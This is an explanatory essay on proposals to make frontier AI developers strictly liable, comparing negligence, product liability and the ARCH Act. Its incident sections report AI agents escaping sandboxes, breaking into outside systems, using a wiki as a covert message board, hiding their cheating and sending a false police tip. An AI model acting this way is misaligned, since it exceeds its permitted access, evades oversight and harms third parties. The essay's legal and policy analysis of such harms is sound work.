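# Strict liability for AI companies: the proposal, its rivals and the evidence

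## What strict liability is and why it is being proposed for AI

Under strict liability, a person or company that causes certain kinds of damage has to pay for it regardless of fault, so having taken care is no defence. It is part of tort law, the area of civil law that lets people sue for compensation when someone harms them. Courts apply strict liability to a fairly short list of activities, including keeping wild animals and blasting with explosives. For most other activities, a victim has to show that somebody was at fault.

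In 2026, campaigners, legal scholars and at least one member of the US Congress proposed applying the same rule to advanced AI. Their main targets are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Interest grew after several of these companies admitted that their AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on computers, websites or accounts) had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the argument so far concerns American law.

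### How a civil claim for harm works

In an ordinary tort claim, the person suing, called the plaintiff, has to prove four elements. The first is that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take care, and the second is that the defendant breached that duty. The third is causation. The plaintiff must show that the damage would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and also that the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The fourth is damage that a court can compensate, such as an injury or wrecked property. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

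A negligence claim fails if any element is missing. A reckless driver who hits nobody owes nothing in tort because there is no damage, and a careful driver who hits a pedestrian may owe nothing because there is no breach. Strict liability would change the outcome only for the careful driver. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and damage, but not breach.

### One break-in under three standards

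Suppose a frontier developer's AI agent, while working on an unrelated task, gets into a hospital's network and corrupts its scheduling records. The hospital cancels three days of operations, pays a security firm to rebuild its systems, and sues the developer. It had never bought anything from the developer or agreed to any terms of service.

Under negligence, the developer is responsible only if it failed to take reasonable care. The hospital therefore has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken but did not, such as running the agent on a sealed network or watching its activity logs. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how courts decide such questions. They look at precedent and expert opinion, and often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They also give a lot of weight to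 a company's failure to follow industry standards and customs.

There is not much of either yet for AI agents. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor cited in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks this makes negligence harder for plaintiffs to prove while norms about reasonable AI safety practice are still forming. The hospital also has to reconstruct decisions that the developer made in private.

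Still, plaintiffs can win cases like this without examining the model's internals. Anat Lior of Drexel University gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event alone. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that juries may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

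If the developer did everything a careful developer would do and the agent still got out, the developer has not breached its duty of care, and the hospital bears its own loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. Courts focus on the product rather than the company's conduct. The hospital has to prove a defect, meaning a flaw in the product's manufacture, design or warnings that makes it less safe than the law requires. American courts developed the modern version in the mid-twentieth century, under which a manufacturer could be liable for a defective product even after taking all reasonable care. As a second Lawfare article recounts, Justice Roger Traynor reasoned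 that mass production had put manufacturing processes, often trade secrets, beyond the public's view.

Lawyers call this "strict products liability", a name that causes much confusion in the AI debate. The maker's care is no defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove the defect. In a dispute over design, this often means pointing to a reasonable alternative design. The hospital would have to argue that different training or tighter built-in limits would have prevented the break-in at an acceptable cost, which is close to arguing that the developer was careless.

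Product liability also applies only to products, and courts are unsure whether an AI model is one, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, points out. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would make AI systems subject to product liability and make defects easier to prove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one.

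Strict liability proper requires neither carelessness nor a defect. A tiger's owner pays when it mauls a visitor, even if the cage was sound. A contractor who blasts rock pays for the neighbour's cracked wall, however expertly the crew set the charges. Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous (or ultrahazardous) activity, one that stays highly risky even when people do it carefully. If running frontier AI agents fell into this category, the hospital would have to prove only that the developer's agent got into its systems and what the intrusion cost.

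That is a much shorter list, but some obstacles remain. Strict liability covers only the danger that justifies it, so someone who slips on a wet floor near the tiger's cage still has to prove negligence. The hospital has to work out whose agent it was, which may be hard if the agent left few traces. A court or legislature would also first have to apply strict liability to AI. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. That leaves legislatures, and the details of a statute could matter as much to the hospital as the principle of strict liability.

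The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Three days of disruption at one hospital might not qualify. If it didn't, the hospital would have to rely on negligence and product liability, which the bill leaves in place.

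### What Fortune reported

Kahn (2026) brought the idea to a wide business readership on 13 October 2026 with *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, in Fortune's AI newsletter. He defined strict liability as responsibility for causing harm regardless of negligence or intention, and used the tiger as his example. He found the interest unsurprising given the latest incidents and the companies' own warnings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just predicted a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open-source models. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning for the public backlash to a large AI-caused disaster, although Kahn noted that the report cited no specific sources.

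Fortune named three drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

All three are predictions about how companies would respond. The threat of damages deters only a company that expects to lose in court and has the money to pay. The worry about open source concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Their developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, so if it had to pay for every resulting harm, it could neither predict nor control the bill. A developer that has to pay for accidents in its customers' products may decide to build those products itself.

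### The incidents of 2026

The argument started after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox (a sealed test environment) in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), puts the number of agents at 700. According to reporting cited by Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents had taken answers to a hacking benchmark, which Porcaro considers fairly benign.

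On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had breached several other services. LawAI (2026) noted that by 24 August Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures. Anthropic eventually disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May.

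OpenAI's list also grew to include a non-public Australian government health portal and a German wiki that agents had used as a covert message board. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* dates the portal breach to June, before the Hugging Face affair. So some of the earliest incidents were among the last to become public, and a victim that doesn't know about a break-in cannot sue over it under any liability standard.

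On 9 October, Anthropic revealed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither came to anything, because the forms were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam. But the company told the governments concerned only months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in its logs.

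The White House responded the same day through its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm". Kahn called this the closest the Trump administration had come to mandating anything from AI developers. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, more cautiously described it as a warning backed by unspecified consequences. On either account, the declaration gives victims no new right to sue. The task force may since have softened its position. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

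Liability for the test incidents looks simpler than much of the coverage suggests, because the developer both built and ran the model, so there was no customer to share the blame. OpenAI failed for nearly a week to notice its own agents' break-in, and would have trouble persuading a jury that it was watching them properly. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry, has already called the company's conduct "reckless". Hugging Face might well win an ordinary negligence case.

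Product liability fits worse because, according to LawAI, it generally applies to things a company has sold or distributed, and one of the models involved was a pre-release version. A developer's internal experiments can hurt outsiders even if no product has reached the market.

I would not, then, be right to treat these incidents as proof that negligence has failed.

The losses were small and the lapses fairly visible, and a careless company pays under either negligence or strict liability. The case for strict liability depends on incidents in which a careful developer causes large damage, and nothing disclosed in 2026 clearly fits that description.

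The incidents did expose gaps elsewhere in the law. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to software acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

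Responsibility is also harder to assign once a customer is involved. Axios describes an Australian user who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The person who lost the place might blame the user, the business that configured the agent, the cloud provider or the company that trained the model, and there are few precedents for choosing among them. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, acknowledged that its own legal risk is uncertain.

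### How much traction?

Whether Kahn's word "traction" is accurate depends on what kind of support one counts, because many prominent people want AI companies to be liable for something, but far fewer have endorsed strict liability.

The Future of Life Institute is the most persistent supporter of strict liability for AI. It asked the European Union to adopt strict liability for general-purpose AI in November 2023, in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023), and it published its American model bill in July 2026. Porcaro called for the ultrahazardous-activity rule the same month. Desai argued in *Strict liability*, in November, that the standard would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI. Weil has also argued for strict liability in his academic work.

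Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which is strict liability in substance. The bill is a discussion draft, according to Trahan's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The supporters named so far are one advocacy group, one member of Congress and a few scholars and commentators. There are surely others, but the coalition is not large.

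More people, and more powerful ones, back some other form of liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He was defending existing law against new rules and refusing to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies, as *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported, though the quote alone could be read as support for strict liability. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, referred specifically to product liability: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted by Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

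The Senate proposals mostly turn on care or defects:

- Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, with civil and criminal liability, which Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
- A March 2026 discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
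- Senate negotiators were working in September on another duty of care, together with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- The AI LEAD Act has endorsements from the American Association for Justice, Encode AI and other groups listed by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The last of these is the hardest to classify. The bill's framework is product liability, so it belongs with the other forms, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists "strict liability" among the claims developers could face under it. The Future of Life Institute belongs on both lists because it also offers a product-liability model bill.

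Published reports up to early December 2026 show no legislature that had passed strict liability for frontier models, or any other liability rule written specifically for them. California came closest to acting on frontier risk, but its laws do not set liability rules for these models. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents and risk assessments, and LawAI thinks that even the Hugging Face breach probably fell below its threshold for mandatory reporting. The two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 provide for independent verification of models and a register of AI auditors, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The European Union has gone further on product liability. A directive due to take effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial software,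 including AI, but it is not specific to frontier models and claimants must still show a defect.

An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should …*, predicted that strict liability would "struggle to gain traction" because of the interests involved. That prediction has been right about legislation so far. Fortune was right about the level of discussion and about general support for making AI companies pay, but much of that support is for rules under which a careful company would owe nothing.

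### The positions

- Supporters of strict liability want frontier developers to pay for the harm their systems cause however careful they were, because they think the activity stays dangerous even when a company does it well.
- Defenders of negligence would make developers pay only when they failed to take reasonable care.
- Under product liability, the developer would pay when a defect in the system's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm.
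- Advocates of liability shields would protect companies from some lawsuits in return for safeguards such as outside audits and disclosure, an exchange that ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls the "carrot".
- Those who prefer rules set in advance want governments to impose safety requirements before a model can do damage, since a court usually awards compensation only afterwards.

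## The case for strict liability: frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, has made the fullest case for strict liability. He starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model that reliably behaves as its developer intends, so a company can follow every recommendation in the field and still release something dangerous. If he is right, some risk remains no matter how careful the company is, and Weil thinks the company that creates this risk should bear its cost.

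### Weil's argument

In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) applied this view to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have made developers liable only if they failed to adopt certain safeguards. Weil supported the safeguards but doubted that they would be enough. He feared that companies would focus on meeting the bill's requirements instead of working out what would make their systems safe.

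Weil sees a similar weakness in ordinary negligence law, because courts look at a narrow set of choices. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't ask whether he needed such a large vehicle, or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. A version of the argument on LawAI's site predicts that judges will ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to develop such a system at all, given the state of safety knowledge.

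Suppose a developer runs all the standard tests on a new model before releasing it, and a criminal then jailbreaks it (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) to run an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Negligence liability could distort a developer's decision about when to release a model. Suppose a new model carries $100 million in expected harm to outsiders, meaning the probability of each accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Standard safeguards cost $5 million and cut the expected harm to $40 million. Waiting six months for better safeguards would cost another $20 million and cut it to $10 million. The wait is worthwhile for society because it costs $20 million and prevents $30 million in expected harm. But if courts regard the standard safeguards as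 reasonable care, a developer liable only for negligence has no financial reason to wait, because it won't have to pay for the remaining $40 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $40 million in damages if it released the model now and $10 million if it waited, so waiting would save it money even after the $20 million cost.

Courts could reach the same result under negligence if they were willing to call the early release itself careless. Weil's argument therefore depends on a prediction about how judges will rule, and there are still too few AI cases to test that prediction.

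Weil also thinks that developers are better placed than regulators to balance safety against innovation, because they know their own systems. Anthropic made a related point in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers opposing SB 1047 in its existing form. It preferred to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe if their safety plans had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards. In the same letter, Anthropic described AI safety as a young field in which "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Weil agreed with that description but argued that if best practices are still a research problem, a company that follows them may not have done enough.

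Weil says the strongest objection to strict liability is that it would inhibit innovation. He replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. That doesn't follow, because a developer may not capture much of the good. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer keeps $3 billion and users get the rest, and causes $4 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $6 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would lose $1 billion and might not release the model. As Weil suggests, the developer could recover some of the difference by raising prices, but only as far as customers will pay them.

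Weil doesn't think liability can deal with everything. He writes that nobody would be entitled to bring a tort suit over election interference or the spread of misinformation, and that companies would still underinvest in safety research because their competitors benefit from it too. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, he would add punitive damages after near misses. After this year's break-ins, Weil (2026) proposed three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

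### Which harms should count

Weil would apply strict liability to harm caused by the unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour of frontier systems. He sets no minimum amount of harm. Other supporters of strict liability for some AI activity disagree with him, and with each other, about which harms justify it.

Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, is mainly concerned with digital infrastructure. He starts from the companies' own account that their models are getting better at hacking and that the models' guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that some danger to computer systems is unavoidable, as flying debris is with dynamite. He has fairly mundane cases in mind, such as data breaches and scams that depend on a model running in the cloud. He also expects that under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research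 to decide what reasonable care required.

Paul Ohm of Georgetown University proposed limiting strict liability to more serious harm when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that he urged it for cases where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes a narrower proposal, limited to serious injuries or deaths connected with a cyber incident, and adds that it would apply to deployers (businesses that use someone else's model) as well as developers. Ohm suggested letting victims sue both developers and deployers for other hacking losses under the main federal hacking statute.

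Ohm started from a different point than Weil. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations, but thought criminal statutes written for human offenders would be hard to apply because of their intent requirements. Strict liability avoids that difficulty. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was planning a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design, although his remark to the witnesses that "if you break it, you pay for it" sounds like strict liability. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence.

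Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, which later became LawAI, had already gone through the possible harms more systematically. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He pointed out that Congress had already created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. He also recommended strict liability for harm that follows when a model copies itself out of its developer's control, alters itself or pursues goals of its own. That last category describes the break-ins of 2026 fairly well, although Arnold said that systems had not displayed such behaviour when he wrote.

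LawAI's later report on insurance, *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), also recommends strict liability for only a subset of AI harms, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses. It would tighten the rules for AI agents and cyber risks but possibly relax them for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, thinks strict liability best suits AI systems that escape. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), he cites *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that ended in 1868, in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The judges held that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must answer for the damage if it does. Desai compares the mill owner to a company that builds software to stay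 in a sandbox and then loses control of it. The comparison suits the Hugging Face affair better than it suits most lawsuits against AI companies. A family's claim that a chatbot gave fatal medical advice, for example, doesn't involve an escape.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies strict liability only to disasters above a certain size. Residual risk alone cannot justify this limit, because a blasting contractor is strictly liable even for a single cracked wall. The institute's reason is that some disasters are too big for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb, which is mainly an argument about compensation. A high threshold also makes the bill easier to defend against the charge that it would punish companies for everyday mistakes.

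### The legal test

American courts usually take their definition of an abnormally dangerous activity from the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They are not statutes, but many courts have adopted their wording. Different states follow different editions.

Section 519 of the Second Restatement (1977) makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the harm it does to people, land or belongings, even if they took the utmost care. The harm has to be of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 tells courts to consider six factors:

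- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to people or their property;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is a matter of common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh the factors together, so an activity can qualify without meeting all six. Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) replaces the list with two requirements. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

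**High risk.** A plaintiff could cite the companies' own statements. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Desai notes that Anthropic's filing for its share offering described extraordinary risks over many pages. According to the unsourced report that Kahn cites, executives at leading companies believe a major incident is inevitable, and expect a cyberattack that could cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. This evidence would help prove that the danger was foreseeable, but it is less useful for proving how large the danger is. Companies selling shares have good reason to list every conceivable risk, since investors may sue them over the ones they leave out.

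The doctrine also depends on the type of harm. Both Restatements are concerned with injuries and damage to physical property, and Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally excluded financial loss and stolen data. He thinks courts might extend it, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm. Otherwise, it would not cover most of what AI agents did in 2026, or help Weil's scam victims, who lost only money.

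**Grave harm.** If a model helped someone build a biological weapon or shut down a city's electricity, nobody would dispute that the harm was great. Weil considers it hard to deny that a system meets the Third Restatement's standard if it could plausibly cause more than $500 million in damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. However, judges would have to rely on forecasts, whereas courts had already seen a good deal of damage from blasting when they made it subject to strict liability.

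**Risk that remains despite care.** The argument depends mostly on this factor. LaCasse reported that witnesses at the September hearing mostly agreed that developers will lose the ability to control frontier systems, even inside test environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, said that safety research was falling behind and that researchers had no reliable technical way to monitor models whose written reasoning people can no longer understand.

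The Hugging Face break-in is poor evidence about the risk that remains when an AI company uses good safeguards. Chris Painter, the president of METR, another testing group, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that went wrong. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. That is alarming, but it is also a lot of activity for a company to miss. Porcaro calls the incident a perfect example of why advanced AI is ultrahazardous, but he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards.

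Judges have refused to impose strict liability when care could have prevented the harm. In 1990, Judge Richard Posner declined to hold a company strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because he thought careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI's lawyers could make a similar argument about a poorly secured sandbox, but they would have to admit that somebody had been careless.

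The Third Restatement also assumes reasonable care by "all actors", including potential victims. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default login details. To the extent that basic precautions by victims would stop AI-assisted attacks, the remaining risk is smaller than the number of attempts suggests. A model that finds flaws nobody else knows about would be a better example for Weil, because even a careful victim can do little about them.

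**Common usage.** Driving kills many people, but courts don't treat it as abnormally dangerous, partly because nearly everyone does it. Weil thinks training a model with more than 10^26 operations is clearly not a common activity, and only a few companies can afford it. Desai sees common usage as a difficulty but thinks lawyers could overcome it when a system that most people can't access goes out of control.

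A court could instead find that frontier AI is in common usage. The official comments on the Third Restatement give gas mains and power lines as examples of common usage, because they reach most homes even if only one company runs them. Frontier models also come from a few companies and reach many people. The answer may depend on whether the court considers training models, selling access to them or running large groups of agents in a hacking test, the last of which is certainly not common.

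The **place** factor comes from activities that are safe in one location and dangerous in another, such as storing explosives in a desert or in a town. A data centre's location has little to do with whom its software might harm. The nearest equivalent might be the choice between testing an agent on a sealed network and testing it on machines connected to the internet.

**Social value.** Courts weigh an activity's value against its dangers only under the Second Restatement. AI companies could cite many valuable uses, including medical research, programming and everyday office work. A plaintiff could answer that blasting is valuable too. Porcaro says that tunnels and mines need it, and that contractors still pay when the debris hits someone.

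### Would a court apply it?

Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably would not treat AI as abnormally dangerous if they see it as socially useful. His prediction has a clear legal basis in states that follow the Second Restatement. In states that follow the Third, a judge who wanted to protect a useful technology would need a reason other than its usefulness, but common usage or the lack of physical harm might provide one.

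Supporters of strict liability are not much more confident than Calo that courts will treat AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil accepts that judges may be reluctant to apply that label to any kind of software development, and Porcaro says the case "isn't a slam-dunk". Desai is more optimistic and considers AI programs likely to qualify.

Calo's objection is strongest against a plaintiff who wants a court to classify AI as a whole as abnormally dangerous, because hardly any judge would put a homework assistant in the same category as dynamite. A plaintiff would have better prospects asking the court to apply strict liability only to running hacking agents on computers with internet access, which is far from common and has much less social value than AI in general. The plaintiff would still have to show physical harm, and that even careful companies cannot run such agents safely. A court that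 accepted this claim would still be a long way from making developers liable for everything their models do.

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face affair won't settle the question of strict liability. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026 under the state's computer-access law. Liu reported that the nonprofit is seeking an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

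A statute would remove much of the uncertainty. Legislators can declare an activity abnormally dangerous without weighing six factors, and can choose which companies and which losses the rule covers, potentially including stolen data or lost income. Ohm prefers legislation because he expects litigation under existing law to produce "a lot of confusing case law". Porcaro thinks state legislatures are well placed to act because tort law is mostly state law.

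Supporters also take a risk by going to a legislature, because lawmakers can restrict liability as well as expand it. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear power plants, and in 2005 it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Weil attributes such exceptions mostly to politics. He also thinks the nuclear example tells us little about AI, because regulators know which rules make a power plant safe but don't know which rules would make a frontier model safe.

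### The ARCH Act

The most developed statutory text is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, which the Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not need to consider common usage or social value.

The Future of Life Institute gives several reasons for strict liability, and they don't all support it equally well. It says that frontier development carries a high degree of risk even with safeguards, which is Weil's argument. It also says that the most powerful companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care, and that victims cannot prove what happened inside a company's laboratory. Negligence law already covers carelessness, at least in principle. A legislature could address the problem of proof by requiring companies to disclose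 their records or to prove that they were careful.

*Harm.* A disaster has to meet only one of the bill's four thresholds, for deaths, injuries, property damage or disrupted infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months, if the models involved belong to one developer. Early victims might therefore have no claim under the bill until enough other people had died. They would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, so the delay would not necessarily prevent them from suing.

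The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets, so states can choose another one. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe of the kind the bill describes. That capability would be fairly easy to prove after a catastrophe, but a company might not know beforehand whether its model qualified.

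The institute's summary describes the covered models as ones trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill applies that threshold to the company, so once a developer has completed one run of that size, its smaller models also appear to be covered if they are capable enough. Anthropic described the agent that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police as a "non-frontier research agent", according to Kahn. If a similar agent caused a catastrophe, the company could be liable under the bill's wording but not under the summary's.

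The ARCH Act would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by including models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, but the ARCH Act has no such provision.

The proposal would bar a developer from arguing in its defence that its model acted autonomously, behaved unexpectedly or had intentions of its own. Arnold called for much the same in 2023, describing "The model did it" as an untenable defence. The rule would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where a company might otherwise argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agents would do.

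Strict liability would help less when a human criminal misuses a model. Under ordinary tort law, a court may decide that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the victim, as Arnold warned. The institute gives a bioweapon as an example of the harm it has in mind, but the general liability clause has no rule about criminals who use a model through the developer's own service, so courts would have to decide whether the model or the criminal caused the deaths.

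Under the bill, victims could sue individually or as a class. A state attorney general could also seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure. The penalty for a blackout could therefore be unlimited even if nobody died, while the cap would still apply to a disaster that killed 200 people without harming critical infrastructure. The bill would exempt deployers and users, restrict how developers pass on liability by contract, and cover released model weights for five years.

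The enforcement clause refers to "a violation of §5", but section 5 only determines who pays after a catastrophe and does not prohibit anything. A court might treat the harm itself as the violation, which would let victims sue as the institute intends. But it would still be unclear what counts as one violation when the attorney general asks for penalties.

The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers accidents before release. It calls "development, training, and release" abnormally dangerous, and a developer could argue that a model still in testing has not gone through all three. That argument might well fail, because the liability rule itself covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. The ambiguity still matters because several of the incidents that made the idea popular happened during tests. Changing "and" to "or" would have removed the doubt.

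### A $1.2 billion outage and a $40 million breach

Suppose a frontier developer's agent corrupts the software of a payments network, and card payments fail in several states for two days. Shops lose $1.1 billion in sales and $100 million worth of fresh food that spoils. In a separate incident, an agent breaks into a hospital's systems and damages its records, and the hospital spends or loses $40 million before it is working normally. Nobody is killed or seriously injured in either case.

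| ARCH Act threshold | $1.2 billion outage | $40 million hospital breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | No | No |
| 500 serious injuries | No | No |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | Probably not, since most of the loss is missed sales | No, unless losses elsewhere count towards the total |
| Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably | Probably not, unless the state depends heavily on the hospital |

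The outage cost more than $1 billion, but the bill counts only "damage to property", which includes spoiled food but usually not missed sales. The shops would have to rely on the infrastructure threshold. The bill borrows a federal definition of infrastructure that covers physical or virtual systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. A large payments network probably qualifies. The bill doesn't define "significant", but a two-day outage across several states should be enough.

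If the same agent had taken down a chain of online clothes shops and caused the same $1.2 billion in losses, the bill would probably not apply.

Even in the payments case, the shops might not recover their lost sales. The bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm", but it defines that harm by its results and does not list the losses victims can claim. A developer would argue that the bill does not change the courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial losses. The shops would answer that liability for disrupted infrastructure means little if it excludes most of the resulting losses.

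The hospital would have a harder time. It is a long way below $1 billion, and one hospital is unlikely to be vital to the whole country. The bill also covers assets whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's own public health or safety. A small state's only major trauma centre might qualify, whereas one of thirty hospitals in a large city almost certainly would not. (The bill actually refers to "any model or asset", where the drafters presumably meant "system".)

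The hospital might still qualify if the same thing happened elsewhere. Twenty-six breaches within a year, at $40 million each, would total $1.04 billion, if courts counted repair bills and corrupted data as property damage. The bill explicitly requires the models to belong to a single developer for deaths and injuries, but its clause on property damage has no such condition. A hospital's lawyers could therefore try to add up breaches by several companies' models, and each company would reply that it should not lose a defence because of what its competitors did.

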